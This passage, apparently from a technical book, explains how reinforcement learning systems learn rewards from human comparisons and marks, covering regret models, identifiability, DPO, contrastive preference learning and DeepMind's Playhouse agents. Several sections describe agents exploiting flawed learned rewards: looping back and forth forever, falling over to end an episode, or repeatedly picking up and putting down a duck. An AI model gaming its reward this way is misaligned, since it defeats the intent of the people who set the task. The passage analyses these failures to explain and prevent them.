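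The large effect of displaying numbers may come partly from the choice of clips. A second round of that experiment added pairs in which one clip ended early. These pairs made up 46% of the comparisons in the partial-return group, 41% in the regret group and 21% in the control group. If they were easier to judge, both influenced groups had an advantage. Displaying the numbers also requires knowing the reward, which reward learning is supposed to find out, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present this method only as a proof of concept.

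Researchers can train people without knowing the reward of the task they care about, because people can practise on a different one. However, the trained groups also saw a different question from the control group. The partial-return group had to say which path had the highest "score so far", and the regret group which had the highest "biggest possible final score". These questions name the quantity directly, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the lessons from that of the wording. Participants also agreed more with the regret rule, rating it 6.3 on average against 4.2 for the partial-return rule, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed).

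### When training didn't transfer

In the more realistic test, people learned a rule in the delivery game and then judged clips from a new game with different rewards, in which a spaceship flies to Earth past asteroids. People trained on partial return followed that rule in the new game, but training on regret made no measurable difference.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game was too tiring. The regret group did report more difficulty focusing than the partial-return group, and rated themselves worse at working out the quantity they had learned. But their average difficulty rating was only 2.4 out of 7, compared with 1.2 in the other group, so few of them can have found focusing very hard.

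The researchers also mention another explanation, that there was less room for improvement. Untrained people's choices already agreed with regret 73% of the time in the new game, and the group trained on regret in the original experiment reached only 75%. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge the quality of decisions by intuition instead of arithmetic.

Rewording the question is the easiest method, but its effects were harder to predict. In one experiment, the researchers added tunnels that moved the van to a randomly chosen tunnel elsewhere on the map, so that a good decision could have a bad result. They asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage people to judge by the change in expected return. This wording didn't significantly improve the fit of the change-in-expected-return model, but it did significantly improve the fit of the regret model. The question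 about better decision-making, meant to encourage people to judge by regret, had no significant effect.

The tunnel experiment also provides the only direct comparison between judging decisions and judging outcomes. In the control group, the change in expected return matched 67.8% of choices and regret matched 65.9%. With ten participants, this difference is too small to show which measure people use.

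A closer fit to the target model usually led to better policies. But although people trained on partial return followed the rule well, training with the partial-return model on their answers often failed to produce a good policy. The data contained too few pairs in which one clip ended early. When the researchers added 50 such pairs with simulated answers, the policies improved.

### How much judges need to know

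All of these experiments used small grids and mostly three-move clips, and the participants knew exactly what every event was worth. They needed to know this for the experiments to measure which model fitted, but in practice researchers use comparisons because nobody can write the reward down. The results also come from people who understood the game well. Knox and colleagues excluded 65% of their participants, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded 33 of the 60 people in the first rewording experiment.

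The regret model needs judges who can tell good decisions from bad ones. A beginner watching chess may see that one player has just captured a piece without seeing that the capture loses the game. The beginner's choices might then follow partial return more closely, with captured pieces as the reward. Knox and colleagues designed the delivery map so that bad moves were obvious but the best moves were hard to find, which made it a limited test of this problem. Regret still predicted people's choices better than partial return did, but the gap between a beginner and an expert is much larger in chess than on a grid of 100 squares.

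Lindner and El-Assady argue that a person's prior knowledge affects which situations they can judge and which kinds of feedback they can give reliably. A novice who couldn't demonstrate a task well might still evaluate it competently with a suitable interface. If so, some judges in a group may judge by regret and others by visible rewards, and a single formula fitted to all of them would describe neither kind of judge accurately.

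People may also choose a clip to teach the agent something, a motive that none of these formulas includes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people sometimes overrode their own judgments because they wanted an AI system to learn a particular norm. Ibarz and colleagues' labellers also rewarded promising movements in Montezuma's Revenge to encourage exploration.

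## What do comparisons leave undetermined about the reward?

Several rewards can fit the same comparisons equally well, even if people answer unlimited questions. This is harmless when all those rewards lead to the same behaviour. Knox and colleagues therefore consider a case where people compare every possible pair of clips of a fixed length infinitely many times. They call a preference model identifiable if every reward that best fits these comparisons has the same best policies as the reward behind people's choices. The regret model meets this definition, but the partial-return model does not always meet it.

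### A constant added to every step

Suppose a robot gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its goal, which ends the episode. Its best policy is to walk straight there. If we add 2 to every reward, the robot earns +1 for every step, and its best policy is to stay away from the goal forever.

The partial-return model predicts the same choices in both cases, because a constant cancels out when the two clips are equally long. No number of comparisons between such clips can show whether the robot should reach the goal or avoid it.

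The problem disappears if every episode has the same length. If every episode lasts 100 steps, the extra 2 per step adds 200 to the return of every policy, so the best policy stays the best. Researchers commonly fix the length of episodes, as Christiano and colleagues did, and Knox and colleagues suggest that this ambiguity may be part of the reason. A method that works in such experiments can still fail on a task that ends when the agent succeeds.

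Shifting the learned rewards to an average of zero doesn't help, because it picks the additive constant without any evidence. If every step has a true reward of −1, subtracting the average leaves 0 for every step, and reaching the goal no longer improves the robot's total reward.

A better solution is to let clips run past the end of the episode and fix the reward for those extra steps at zero. Suppose one clip shows three steps that don't reach the goal, and another shows one step that reaches it and then two empty steps. With a reward of −1 per step, the totals are −3 and −1, so the model predicts that people choose the second clip 88% of the time. With +1 per step, the totals are 3 and 1, and the predicted rate falls to 12%. This is why the partial-return model recovered in the delivery van study once the data included clips that ended early.

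### Choices without mistakes

The second failure occurs when people always choose the clip with the higher partial return. Suppose an agent can play safe and get 0, or take a gamble with equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If the prize were 9, the gamble would be worth −0.5 and the agent should play safe. But in both cases, someone who compares clips of the three outcomes ranks the win first, the safe choice second and the loss last, so their choices don't determine whether the agent should gamble.

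A person who judges by regret prefers both gambling clips to the safe one when the prize is 11, even the clip that ends in a loss, but prefers the safe clip to both when the prize is 9. The change in expected return has the same weakness here as partial return, because it also depends on whether the gamble wins.

The failure can occur even when nothing is random. Suppose an agent can leave a room by a shortcut, which takes one step with a reward of −5, or by a detour of two steps. The detour is better if each of its steps has a reward of −2 and worse if each has a reward of −3. Someone who compares single steps prefers a detour step to the shortcut in both cases. Comparing two-step clips would settle this example, but Knox and colleagues show how to construct, for any fixed clip length, a detour that is too long.

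Noise in people's choices can supply the missing information, because it shows how large the differences in reward are. Suppose we divide the amounts in the gamble by ten, so that the loss is 1 and the prize is either 1.1 or 0.9. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose the safe clip over the loss 73% of the time. They choose the win over the safe clip 75% of the time if the prize is 1.1 and 71% if it is 0.9. Comparing these rates shows whether the prize is larger than the loss.

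With the original amounts, the same information comes only from extremely rare mistakes. People would choose the safe clip over the win about once in 60,000 comparisons with a prize of 11 and once in 8,100 with a prize of 9. The inference also depends on the noise in human choices following the logistic curve exactly, and it may not.

### One-step clips and the discount factor

Many tasks use a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts as γ^t times its size. Suppose an agent can get 5 now or 8 two steps later. With γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth 8 × 0.81 = 6.48 and the agent should wait. With γ = 0.7, it is worth 3.92 and the agent should take the 5.

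If clips last only one step, the partial-return model predicts the same choices for every discount factor γ, because it multiplies the reward by γ^0, which is 1. Under this model, comparisons therefore can't show whether the agent should wait for later rewards. The regret model doesn't have this problem, because regret includes the value of what comes after the step.

This matters for chatbots because developers usually treat a whole answer as one step, so a conversation has many steps. The comparisons contain no information about how much a good answer now is worth relative to a better conversation later.

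### Why regret is identifiable

Knox and colleagues' proof that regret is identifiable takes four steps:

1. With unlimited comparisons of every pair, the best-fitting reward must reproduce all the choice probabilities exactly.
2. People choose the clip with less regret more than half the time, and choose equally often when the regrets are equal. The probabilities therefore rank all the clips by regret, and the fitted reward must produce the same ranking as the true one.
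3. Regret is never below zero, and it is zero only if every action in the clip is a best action. The clips at the top of the ranking are therefore exactly those without a wrong decision.
4. Every best action in every state appears in at least one of these clips. The top of the ranking therefore determines all the best policies, which must be the same for both rewards.

The proof assumes that people judge by regret, that they compare every possible pair of clips, and that the learning system searches over every possible reward and discount factor. The first assumption is the most doubtful, since regret predicted the choices in the van study only modestly better than a coin toss. The proof doesn't require Bradley–Terry's logistic curve or any noise in people's choices. The theorem concerns only the best behaviour, so the fitted reward can still differ from the true one.

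### Which rewards remain possible

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes more generally which changes to a reward leave people's choices the same, assuming that choices depend on return and that the discount factor is known.

One such change is potential shaping. We assign a potential Φ(s) to each state, with zero for final states, and add γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step. For the cup robot, let the potential be minus the distance to the table and let γ be 1. Each move right then earns 1 more than before, and each move left earns 1 less. Every episode from square 1 to the table gains exactly 4, so the shaping can't change which episode is best. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that potential shaping never changes the best policy.

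The table lists what unlimited choices of each kind leave undetermined.

| Kind of choice | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Between clips, with Bradley–Terry noise | Rewards for steps that can't happen |
| Between complete episodes, with Bradley–Terry noise | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
| Between clips, without mistakes | At least the overall scale and rewards for steps that can't happen, and in some tasks everything about possible steps except the sign and order of their rewards |
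| Between lotteries over complete episodes, without mistakes | The overall scale, the same potential shaping, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |

The problem with constants does not arise in the first row because Skalse and colleagues allow clips of any length, including empty ones, so a person could compare one step with no steps. Few researchers ask such questions, and it is not clear how a person would answer them. Researchers could also settle the gamble between 11 and −10 by asking people directly whether they would take it, as in the last row.

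A reward that is good enough for one environment may also fail in another. The earlier lottery ticket costs 1 and has a one in a thousand chance of winning 100. Buying it loses 0.9 on average, so someone who judges by regret makes the same choices whether the reward is 99 for a winning ticket and −1 for a losing one, or −0.9 for both. If the chance of winning rises to one in fifty, the average under the first reward becomes +1, so the agent should buy, but the average under the second is still −0.9.

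Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem affects any data that depend on the reward only through Q*, the expected total reward after an action. If an action's possible results change, a reward learned from such data can give that action any average reward. Regret is a difference between such values, so comparisons based on regret identify the best behaviour in the environment where people judged it, but not necessarily in others. Noisy choices based on partial return determine the reward of each possible outcome separately, which makes them more useful when the odds of those outcomes change, provided people choose that way.

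### When the fitted reward is an advantage

Most systems fit the partial-return model, although people's choices seem to follow regret more closely. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) works out what such systems learn. The partial-return model adds up the reward at each step and the regret model adds up the advantage, but the two are otherwise the same. So if people judge by regret, the network that researchers call a reward model has learned the advantage.

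This mistake would be harmless if the network learned the advantage exactly. In every state, the best actions have an advantage of zero and all others have a negative advantage. An agent that receives advantages as rewards can therefore get a total of zero at best, and only by always taking a best action, whatever the discount factor. For actions with predictable results, the advantage is the original reward after potential shaping, with V* as the potential.

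The agent can also use the learned numbers without further training by acting greedily, which means choosing the action with the highest number in each state. This is safe even if the numbers contain an unknown constant, because the constant raises every action's number equally, but training the agent to collect the numbers as rewards is not safe in that case. The table shows what happens to the robot that should walk to its goal, where a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2.

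| Constant added | Step towards | Step away | One step away and back | Greedy robot | Robot trained on the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | Reaches the goal | Reaches the goal |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 | Reaches the goal | Reaches the goal |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | Reaches the goal | Walks back and forth for ever |

Training fails in the last row because the robot can gain reward by leaving a state and returning to it, and can repeat this without limit. The opposite error can occur in tasks that should never end. If a robot has to keep its balance and the constant is −0.5, each step of good balancing lowers its total reward by 0.5, so the robot gets a higher total by falling over and ending the episode.

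Knox and colleagues tested this explanation in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds, with simulated choices based on regret. Greedy agents and trained agents did equally well in all but 75 runs. In 73 of these, the explanation correctly predicted which agent did better, based on whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or negative total and whether the best policy ended the episode.

Including steps after the end of an episode moved the highest number in each state closer to zero, but not all the way. Subtracting that highest number from every number in the state removed the error, and both kinds of agent then behaved identically. The researchers don't recommend this, because it could change the best policy if people judge by partial return.

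Treating the advantage as a reward can even speed up learning. In 100 tasks, a standard algorithm improved faster with learned advantages than with the true reward, because the advantage shows immediately whether an action was a mistake. This may help explain why systems based on partial return often work well even though that model describes people's comparisons poorly.

Developers usually train a chatbot to maximise the score of its next answer, ignoring later turns in the conversation. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, but correct if it is an advantage, which already accounts for future rewards. Knox and colleagues offer this as a reinterpretation of existing methods, not as evidence that labellers judge answers by their advantage.

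### Contrastive preference learning

If the comparisons reveal the advantage, the system may not need a separate reward model at all. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, fit a policy directly to the comparisons. Their derivation starts from a version of reinforcement learning that rewards the agent for keeping its behaviour varied:

1. The agent maximises the sum of r(s, a) − α ln π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. The second term is a bonus for taking unlikely actions, and α sets its size.
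2. The best policy for this goal chooses actions in proportion to e^(Q*(s, a)/α). The value V*(s) is α times the logarithm of the sum of these terms over all actions.
3. Dividing each term by their sum therefore gives π*(a | s) = e^((Q*(s, a) − V*(s))/α) = e^(A*(s, a)/α), where A* is the advantage.
4. Taking logarithms gives A*(s, a) = α ln π*(a | s).
5. Replacing the advantages in the regret model with these logarithms gives each clip a Bradley–Terry score of α Σ ln π(a_t | s_t).

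The researchers then train the policy with the usual loss, so that it gives higher probabilities to the actions in preferred clips. With discounting, the logarithms for later steps count for less. Suppose α is 1, there is no discounting, and the policy walks towards the goal with probability 0.88 and away from it with probability 0.12. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.13 and −2.12. The sum for two steps towards the goal is about 4 higher than the sum for two steps away, so the policy implies that people choose the clip that moves towards the goal 98% of the time.

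This model leaves no constant undetermined, because the probabilities of the actions in each state must add up to one. With unlimited choices based on regret, the method provably finds the best policy for the goal in step 1. But with limited data, many policies remain possible. In an example from Hejna and colleagues, people compare only the first two of three actions and choose each half the time. A policy with probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% fits these choices exactly as well as one with 10%, 10% and 80%, which usually takes the action nobody has judged.

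To avoid this, they multiply the losing clip's score by a number λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, each observed choice has a probability of 41% under the first policy in the example and 24% under the second, so training favours the first, which sticks to actions in the data.

They tested the method on six Meta-World robot-arm tasks, using recordings of policies that succeeded about half the time. A program supplied the comparisons by estimating the regret of 64-step clips. With 10,000 comparisons, the method did better than the alternatives on five of the six tasks. When the policies worked from images, it did about as well as a method that learned a reward first, but trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 and used less than a quarter as many parameters.

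The results with human comparisons were less consistent. The table uses Kim and colleagues' data on simulated walking and hopping, where an expert scores 100. The "expert" recordings include expert behaviour, and the "replay" recordings come from an agent that was still learning.

| Recordings | Markovian reward | Preference Transformer | Contrastive preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
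| Walking, replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopping, expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopping, replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

Hejna and colleagues suspect that the result on the walking replays was poor because one person had labelled those clips by a rule planned in advance, and that rule may not match regret. Each dataset also had only 100 or 500 human comparisons, so they first trained a network to predict people's choices and used its predictions as extra labels. The method therefore still relied on a learned model of people's choices, although it did not learn a reward for each step.

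### Direct preference optimisation

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) had already introduced a similar shortcut for chatbots. It starts from the usual training goal, which is to maximise the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the starting model. A larger β keeps the chatbot closer to the starting model.

1. For any reward r, the best policy is π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). Here π_ref is the starting model, and Z(x) makes the probabilities of all answers to prompt x add up to one.
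2. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β ln Z(x).
3. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The term β ln Z(x) is the same for both and cancels out, which is fortunate because computing Z(x) would require a sum over all possible answers.
4. The loss for one comparison is therefore −ln [1 / (1 + e^(−d))], where d is β ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] for the winner minus the same quantity for the loser.

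For example, suppose the starting model gives answer A a probability of 10% and answer B a probability of 20%, and training changes these to 15% and 10%. With β = 1, the implied rewards are ln 1.5 = 0.41 and ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference of 1.10 implies that people choose A 75% of the time. With β = 0.1, the ratio of A's probability to B's would have to grow by a factor of 3^10, or about 59,000, instead of 3 to imply the same preference.

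The comparisons can't determine a constant added to the rewards of all answers to one prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this does no harm, because rewards that differ only by such a constant have the same best policy. They also show that their formula can represent every reward that the Bradley–Terry model can distinguish. But the loss depends only on the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, so final probabilities of 1.5% for A and 1% for B fit the comparison as well as 15% and 10%. In both cases, the remaining probability goes to answers that nobody has judged.

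Hejna and colleagues show that direct preference optimisation is a special case of their approach, with single-step clips that start from the same state. Extending direct preference optimisation to longer clips means replacing ln π with ln (π / π_ref) at every step. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) describes this version and repeats the original arguments that summed rewards describe people's choices poorly and that the reinforcement learning stage is computationally difficult.

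In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 preferred their system's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a system trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. Human judges preferred its summaries to the other system's in 58% of direct comparisons. On news articles, which neither system had trained on, its win rate against human-written summaries was 36%, compared with 26% for the other system. The largest models had six billion parameters, and the researchers left open how well the method would work with much larger ones. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with making training simpler and more stable.

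## How can moments within one episode be compared?

Direct preference optimisation compares two answers to the same prompt, which are easy to get because a chatbot can answer a prompt repeatedly. Five minutes of activity in a house are much harder to repeat. The agents in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* act in the Playhouse, a simulated home whose rooms, toys and furniture change between episodes. A person, the setter, gives instructions and asks questions, and the agent, the solver, tries to respond. The setter may ask for a tower of books in one episode and ask what colour a lamp is in another.

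The Interactive Agents Team compared moments within one episode instead of comparing repeated attempts at it, because long attempts diverge even from the same start. For example, a setter who receives the wrong book will say something different from one who receives the right book. With a physical robot, it is also tedious to put everything back where it was for a second attempt. The team called its model the Inter-temporal Bradley–Terry model, after the economists' term for choices between outcomes at different times.

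### What the raters marked

Raters watched recordings from the solver's viewpoint, moved back and forth through them, and clicked to mark important moments. They marked a moment as positive if the solver had completed an instruction or come closer to completing it, and as negative if it had made a clear mistake or done something irrelevant.

The guidelines use the example task of putting an orange duck on a shelf in the bedroom. Picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf are positive events. Picking up a different object, wandering into another room and knocking things over are negative events. Raters also marked everything the solver said. If the setter asks for "the ball" in a box and the solver replies "The white or the red one?", raters mark the reply as positive because the question is relevant.

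These raters judged that something good or bad had just happened, and the team interpreted a positive mark as a preference for the time after it over the time before it. No rater had to choose between two moments shown side by side, so the experiments in which people compared more accurately than they scored don't directly support this method. The marks do share one advantage with comparisons, since raters need no numerical scale.

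### From marks to pairs

A neural network takes in the images and dialogue up to time t and outputs one number, the utility U_t. These numbers form the episode's utility trace. For every earlier time a and later time b in the episode, the training algorithm chooses the loss according to the marks between them. Here σ is the logistic function.

- If there are only positive marks, the loss is −ln σ(U_b − U_a), which pushes the later utility up and the earlier one down.
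- If there are only negative marks, the loss is −ln σ(U_a − U_b), which pushes the later utility down and the earlier one up.
- If there are marks of both kinds, the algorithm drops the pair.
- If there are no marks, the loss is C × (U_b − U_a)², which pulls the two utilities together. The constant C sets the weight of this penalty.

Suppose an episode has six moments, numbered 0 to 5, with a positive mark between 1 and 2 and a negative mark between 3 and 4. The table shows what happens to each of the 15 pairs of moments.

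| Earlier time | Later time 1 | Later time 2 | Later time 3 | Later time 4 | Later time 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Penalty | Up | Up | Dropped | Dropped |
| 1 | | Up | Up | Dropped | Dropped |
| 2 | | | Penalty | Down | Down |
| 3 | | | | Down | Down |
| 4 | | | | | Penalty |

Four pairs raise the later utility, four lower it, four are excluded and three receive the penalty. If all the utilities start at zero and we adjust them directly, one step of size 0.1 changes them to −0.1, −0.1, 0.2, 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1. The trace rises by 0.3 at the positive mark, falls by 0.3 at the negative one and stays flat elsewhere.

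This algorithm comes from the paper's appendix and doesn't match the equation in the main text. For a positive mark, that equation contains ln σ(U_a − U_b), with the earlier utility first and no minus sign in front. Maximising this as a log-likelihood would wrongly raise the earlier utility. Minimising it as a loss would raise the later one, but the updates would grow as the gap widened. The algorithm correctly raises the later utility, with updates that shrink as the prediction improves.

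Dropping the mixed pairs makes sense because a rater who marks a step forward and then a mistake hasn't said whether the solver ended up better or worse off than before. But then no pair directly compares time 5 with time 0. Which one the network scores higher depends on the sizes of the rise and the fall, which it learns from other pairs.

### Why unmarked pairs matter

Many recordings show long runs of good behaviour, so all the marks in an episode may be positive. A network could then predict them by acting as a clock, raising the utility by 1 at every step. With a single positive mark between times 1 and 2, the clock correctly ranks all eight pairs that span the mark. An agent rewarded with this trace would gain by letting time pass.

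The squared penalty discourages this. Seven pairs have no mark between them, and the squared gaps in the clock's trace over these pairs sum to 21. A trace that jumps at the mark and is flat elsewhere has a penalty of zero.

The penalty treats an unmarked pair much like a tie. Counting a tie as half a win for each side gives a loss of about ln 2 + d²/8 for a small gap d, so setting C = 1/8 has nearly the same effect unless the gap is large. However, a rater may leave a stretch unmarked either because nothing happened or because they missed something that did happen.

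Those missed events also determine how large the jumps become. If raters always marked a certain event as positive, a larger jump would always fit better, as with an item that wins every comparison. If they sometimes overlook the event, the best jump is finite. With C = 1/8 and no other marks nearby, it is about 1.0 if they mark half of these events and about 2.6 if they mark 90%. The size of a jump therefore partly measures how noticeable an event is, which may have little to do with its importance.

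The penalty also applies across changes of task. When the setter gives a new instruction, the solver is far from its new goal, but nobody marks this as a mistake. The utility should therefore stay level, then rise again as the solver makes progress on the new task. So U_t measures how well the episode has gone so far, not how close the solver is to its current goal. The network needs memory to compute this, because one image can't show how many earlier tasks went well.

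### The rise in utility as a reward

The agent's reward for a step is the change in utility:

r_t = U_(t+1) − U_t

Adding up the rewards of an episode that ends at time T gives

(U_1 − U_0) + (U_2 − U_1) + … + (U_T − U_(T−1)) = U_T − U_0

The intermediate utilities cancel, just as the state values did in the sum of regrets. The total resembles the change in expected return, but it uses a utility learned from raters' marks instead of the true state values.

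The comparisons never link one episode's trace to another's, so they don't determine how high each trace is. This does no harm, because adding the same number to every utility in an episode doesn't change the rewards. The constant that caused trouble for partial return was added to the reward at every step. Here, such a constant would make the trace drift steadily upward, like the clock's, and the penalty on unmarked pairs discourages this.

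The reward also has the form of potential shaping, but it isn't added to another reward, and the final utility can take any value instead of being fixed at zero. An agent therefore gains by ending the episode at a higher utility.

If utility depended only on the present state, an agent that picked up a duck and put it back would return to the same utility and gain nothing. But the network's output depends on the whole episode so far, so the utility may not return to its earlier value. Raters might mark pick-ups reliably but often overlook put-downs. Putting the duck down would then lower the utility by less than picking it up raised it, and the agent could collect reward by repeating the two actions.

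### What discounting changes

The total U_T − U_0 depends only on the ends of the episode, but the team trained its agents with a discount factor of 0.96. A reward that arrives 17 steps later then counts for half as much, and one that arrives 50 steps later counts for 13%. The sum no longer collapses to the two ends. Collecting the terms for each utility gives

Σ γ^t r_t = (1 − γ)(U_1 + γU_2 + … + γ^(T−2) U_(T−1)) + γ^(T−1) U_T − U_0

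The weights on U_1 to U_T add up to one, so the agent maximises a weighted average of its future utilities minus its present utility. Most of the weight is on the near future.

Discounting favours quick work, but it can also favour the wrong behaviour by making the agent short-sighted when the raters are not. Suppose an action raises the utility by 1 now and lowers it by 1 fifty steps later. Without discounting the two changes cancel, but with a discount factor of 0.96 per step the agent gains 1 − 0.13 = 0.87. If an action instead lowers the utility by 1 now and raises it by 3 fifty steps later, it is worth 2 without discounting and −0.61 with it, so the agent avoids it.

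With the reward γU_(t+1) − U_t instead, the utilities in the middle of the episode would cancel again, leaving a discounted total of γ^T U_T − U_0. The agent would still prefer to reach a high final utility sooner.

### Five million marks

The team collected 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, about 14 per episode. If every episode ran for its full five minutes, the recordings total about 30,000 hours. Christiano and colleagues had used 5,500 human comparisons for each Atari game. Most episodes had only one rater, so the data contain little direct evidence of how often raters agree.

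The recordings came from three kinds of session. In the first, both players were people, and these sessions mostly contained long stretches of good behaviour. In the second, a person gave instructions to an agent trained to imitate people. In the third, a second person also watched the agent, took control when it was clearly failing, finished the task and handed control back, so these sessions contain mistakes followed by corrections.

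The reward model had the same basic design as the agent and started from the imitation agent's parameters. Besides predicting the marks, it learned to imitate people's actions and to tell whether images and words came from the same episode. The three losses had equal weight.

The team also created examples of bad behaviour. For each episode, with probability 0.33, it either swapped the setter's instruction for one from another episode or replaced something the solver had said with a remark from elsewhere. After a swap, a solver that places a duck on a shelf is making a mistake if the new instruction asks for something else. Without such examples, a network might learn that picking things up is generally good and pay little attention to the instruction.

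Training with live setters would have taken too much of their time, so the agents trained with recorded ones. Each training episode started from the layout at the beginning of a recording and replayed the setter's words and movements step by step while the agent acted freely. A recorded setter can't react to the agent. If the agent asks which ball the setter means, the reward model may give the question a high score, but the setter carries on as in the recording. The agents also continued to imitate human players throughout this stage, so the marks refined a policy that was already competent.

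### How well the agents did

The reward model's outputs over time looked sensible in the example episodes. When a setter asked for a row of yellow fruit, the reward rose as the agent picked up and placed a yellow fruit and fell when it grabbed a red one. The team also replaced the agent's correct answer to a question in one episode with wrong answers. The model gave these negative rewards, and it scored nonsensical answers lower than plausible mistakes.

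The predicted reward rose steadily during training, by similar amounts on familiar and unfamiliar episodes, so the agents hadn't merely memorised particular instructions. But the same reward model produced all the figures, so they can't show that the agents were behaving better.

More independent evidence comes from tests that didn't use the reward model:

- **A scripted task.** A program asked the agent to put one object next to another and checked the result. Imitation stopped improving after about 700,000 updates, and reinforcement learning then roughly doubled the success rate. It also helped on five other scripted tasks.
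- **Recorded scenarios.** The team chose 162 scenarios from sessions in which people had tried to find instructions that would be hard for the agent. Raters judged ten attempts at each. The new agent did significantly better than the imitation agent, and also beat an imitation agent with more than twice as many parameters.
- **Live sessions.** People gave the agents about 3.5 instructions in five minutes and then judged whether the interaction had succeeded. The new agent succeeded 89% of the time.

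The paper describes this last figure as 93% of the human success rate in some places and 92% in others. DeepMind's 2022 announcement of the work, *Building interactive agents in video game worlds*, also gives 92%. These percentages imply that people in the solver's role succeeded about 96% or 97% of the time.

Another comparison also supports using human judgment. Agents trained with exact, programmed rewards for the six scripted tasks did well on those tasks but poorly on the 162 scenarios. Their rewards were correct but covered only a narrow part of what people asked for.

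The team then tested repeated rounds of feedback on one kind of request, building towers. It collected 55,000 episodes with the imitation agent, gathered marks on them and trained a new agent. It then repeated the process with another 66,000 episodes from the new agent. According to DeepMind, the success rate rose from 28% for the imitation agent to 57% after the first round and 72% after the second, compared with 61% for people. The second round added more data as well as examples of the first-round agent's mistakes, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefits of the two.

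### Predicting the marks instead

A simpler approach is to predict the marks themselves. The team built a classifier that gives the probability of a positive mark, a negative mark or no mark at each step. During the agent's training, they sampled one of the three from these probabilities and used 1, −1 or 0, respectively, as the reward. The resulting agent did better than the imitation agent but significantly worse than the one trained on changes in utility.

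One possible reason is that raters may click a little early or late, while the classifier has to predict the exact step. Such errors don't affect most pairs of times. In an episode with 100 times and one positive mark in the middle, 2,500 pairs span the mark. If the rater clicks one step later, 2,450 of those pairs still span it. The sampling also adds noise to the classifier's rewards. The team didn't test these explanations separately.

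The experiments also include no reward model trained on choices between clips from different episodes. They show only that marks can improve an agent that has learned by imitation. The case for comparing moments in such open-ended settings therefore still depends on the argument that whole episodes are too dissimilar to compare.

### Where marks can mislead

Raters can't say how much a mark matters. Suppose an agent picks up the duck, carries it into the bedroom and then throws it out of the window. This could earn two positive marks and one negative one. If each mark moves the utility by the same amount, the utility ends higher than it began, even though the agent has failed the task.

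The algorithm doesn't give all marks exactly equal influence either. In an episode with six times and one mark, nine pairs of times span the mark if it is in the middle, but only five do if it is between the first two times. A mark close to one of the opposite sign also loses pairs, because the algorithm drops those that span both. These differences come from the positions of the marks, not from what the raters thought important.

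Marks also tend to reflect what is easy to judge at the time. The team warns that an agent may avoid an action that raters often mark as a step backwards, even when a longer task requires it. For example, the team's guidelines count wandering into a room other than the bedroom as a negative event, but if the duck is in the living room, the solver has to go there first. A hurried rater might still mark this necessary detour as negative. Judging longer stretches as a whole would help, but would leave far fewer judgments to learn from.

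The gains were smaller for answering questions than for moving and handling objects, and the team doesn't establish why. Replayed setters probably hindered conversation because they couldn't respond, and the training setup weighted updates to the language policy at 0.1, compared with 0.5 for movement. The team also tried using trained agents as setters, which could respond. Solvers trained with these setters did as well as the others in live sessions and on easier scenarios, but worse on difficult ones.

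The reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what raters have seen. The team describes the model's judgments as useful for behaviour close to the current policy's, so people must keep marking new episodes as the agent improves. Ibarz and colleagues exposed the same weakness by freezing their reward models. Comparing moments doesn't remove it, because raters still mark only behaviour that has already happened.

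### Later work

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats judgments within one episode as a separate class of feedback and credits the Interactive Agents Team with introducing this kind of preference. It also describes two earlier, related methods. In 2018, Yuchen Cui and Scott Niekum had people divide a trajectory into good and bad parts. In 2020, Serkan Cabi and colleagues had people draw a curve of the reward over time while watching a recording. The curve gives a number for every step, so it also shows how much better one moment is than another, but people must use a consistent scale.

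The known evidence for the full Inter-temporal Bradley–Terry method comes from one team's experiments in one simulated house. There are no known replications or later projects that train agents with the model, although companies may have used it without publishing the results. The amount of data it took may have discouraged others.

In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023), Du, Konyushkova and colleagues at DeepMind later used another kind of label in the same house. They trained a model on 546,887 trajectories to answer questions such as whether the agent had placed a cactus to the left of a sofa. Raters recorded only whether the task had succeeded and, if so, when. Du and colleagues argue that preferences aren't always the most natural feedback when a task has a clear goal. With success labels, an agent can't earn reward for three promising moves and a failure, but it also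 gets no credit for useful steps along the way.

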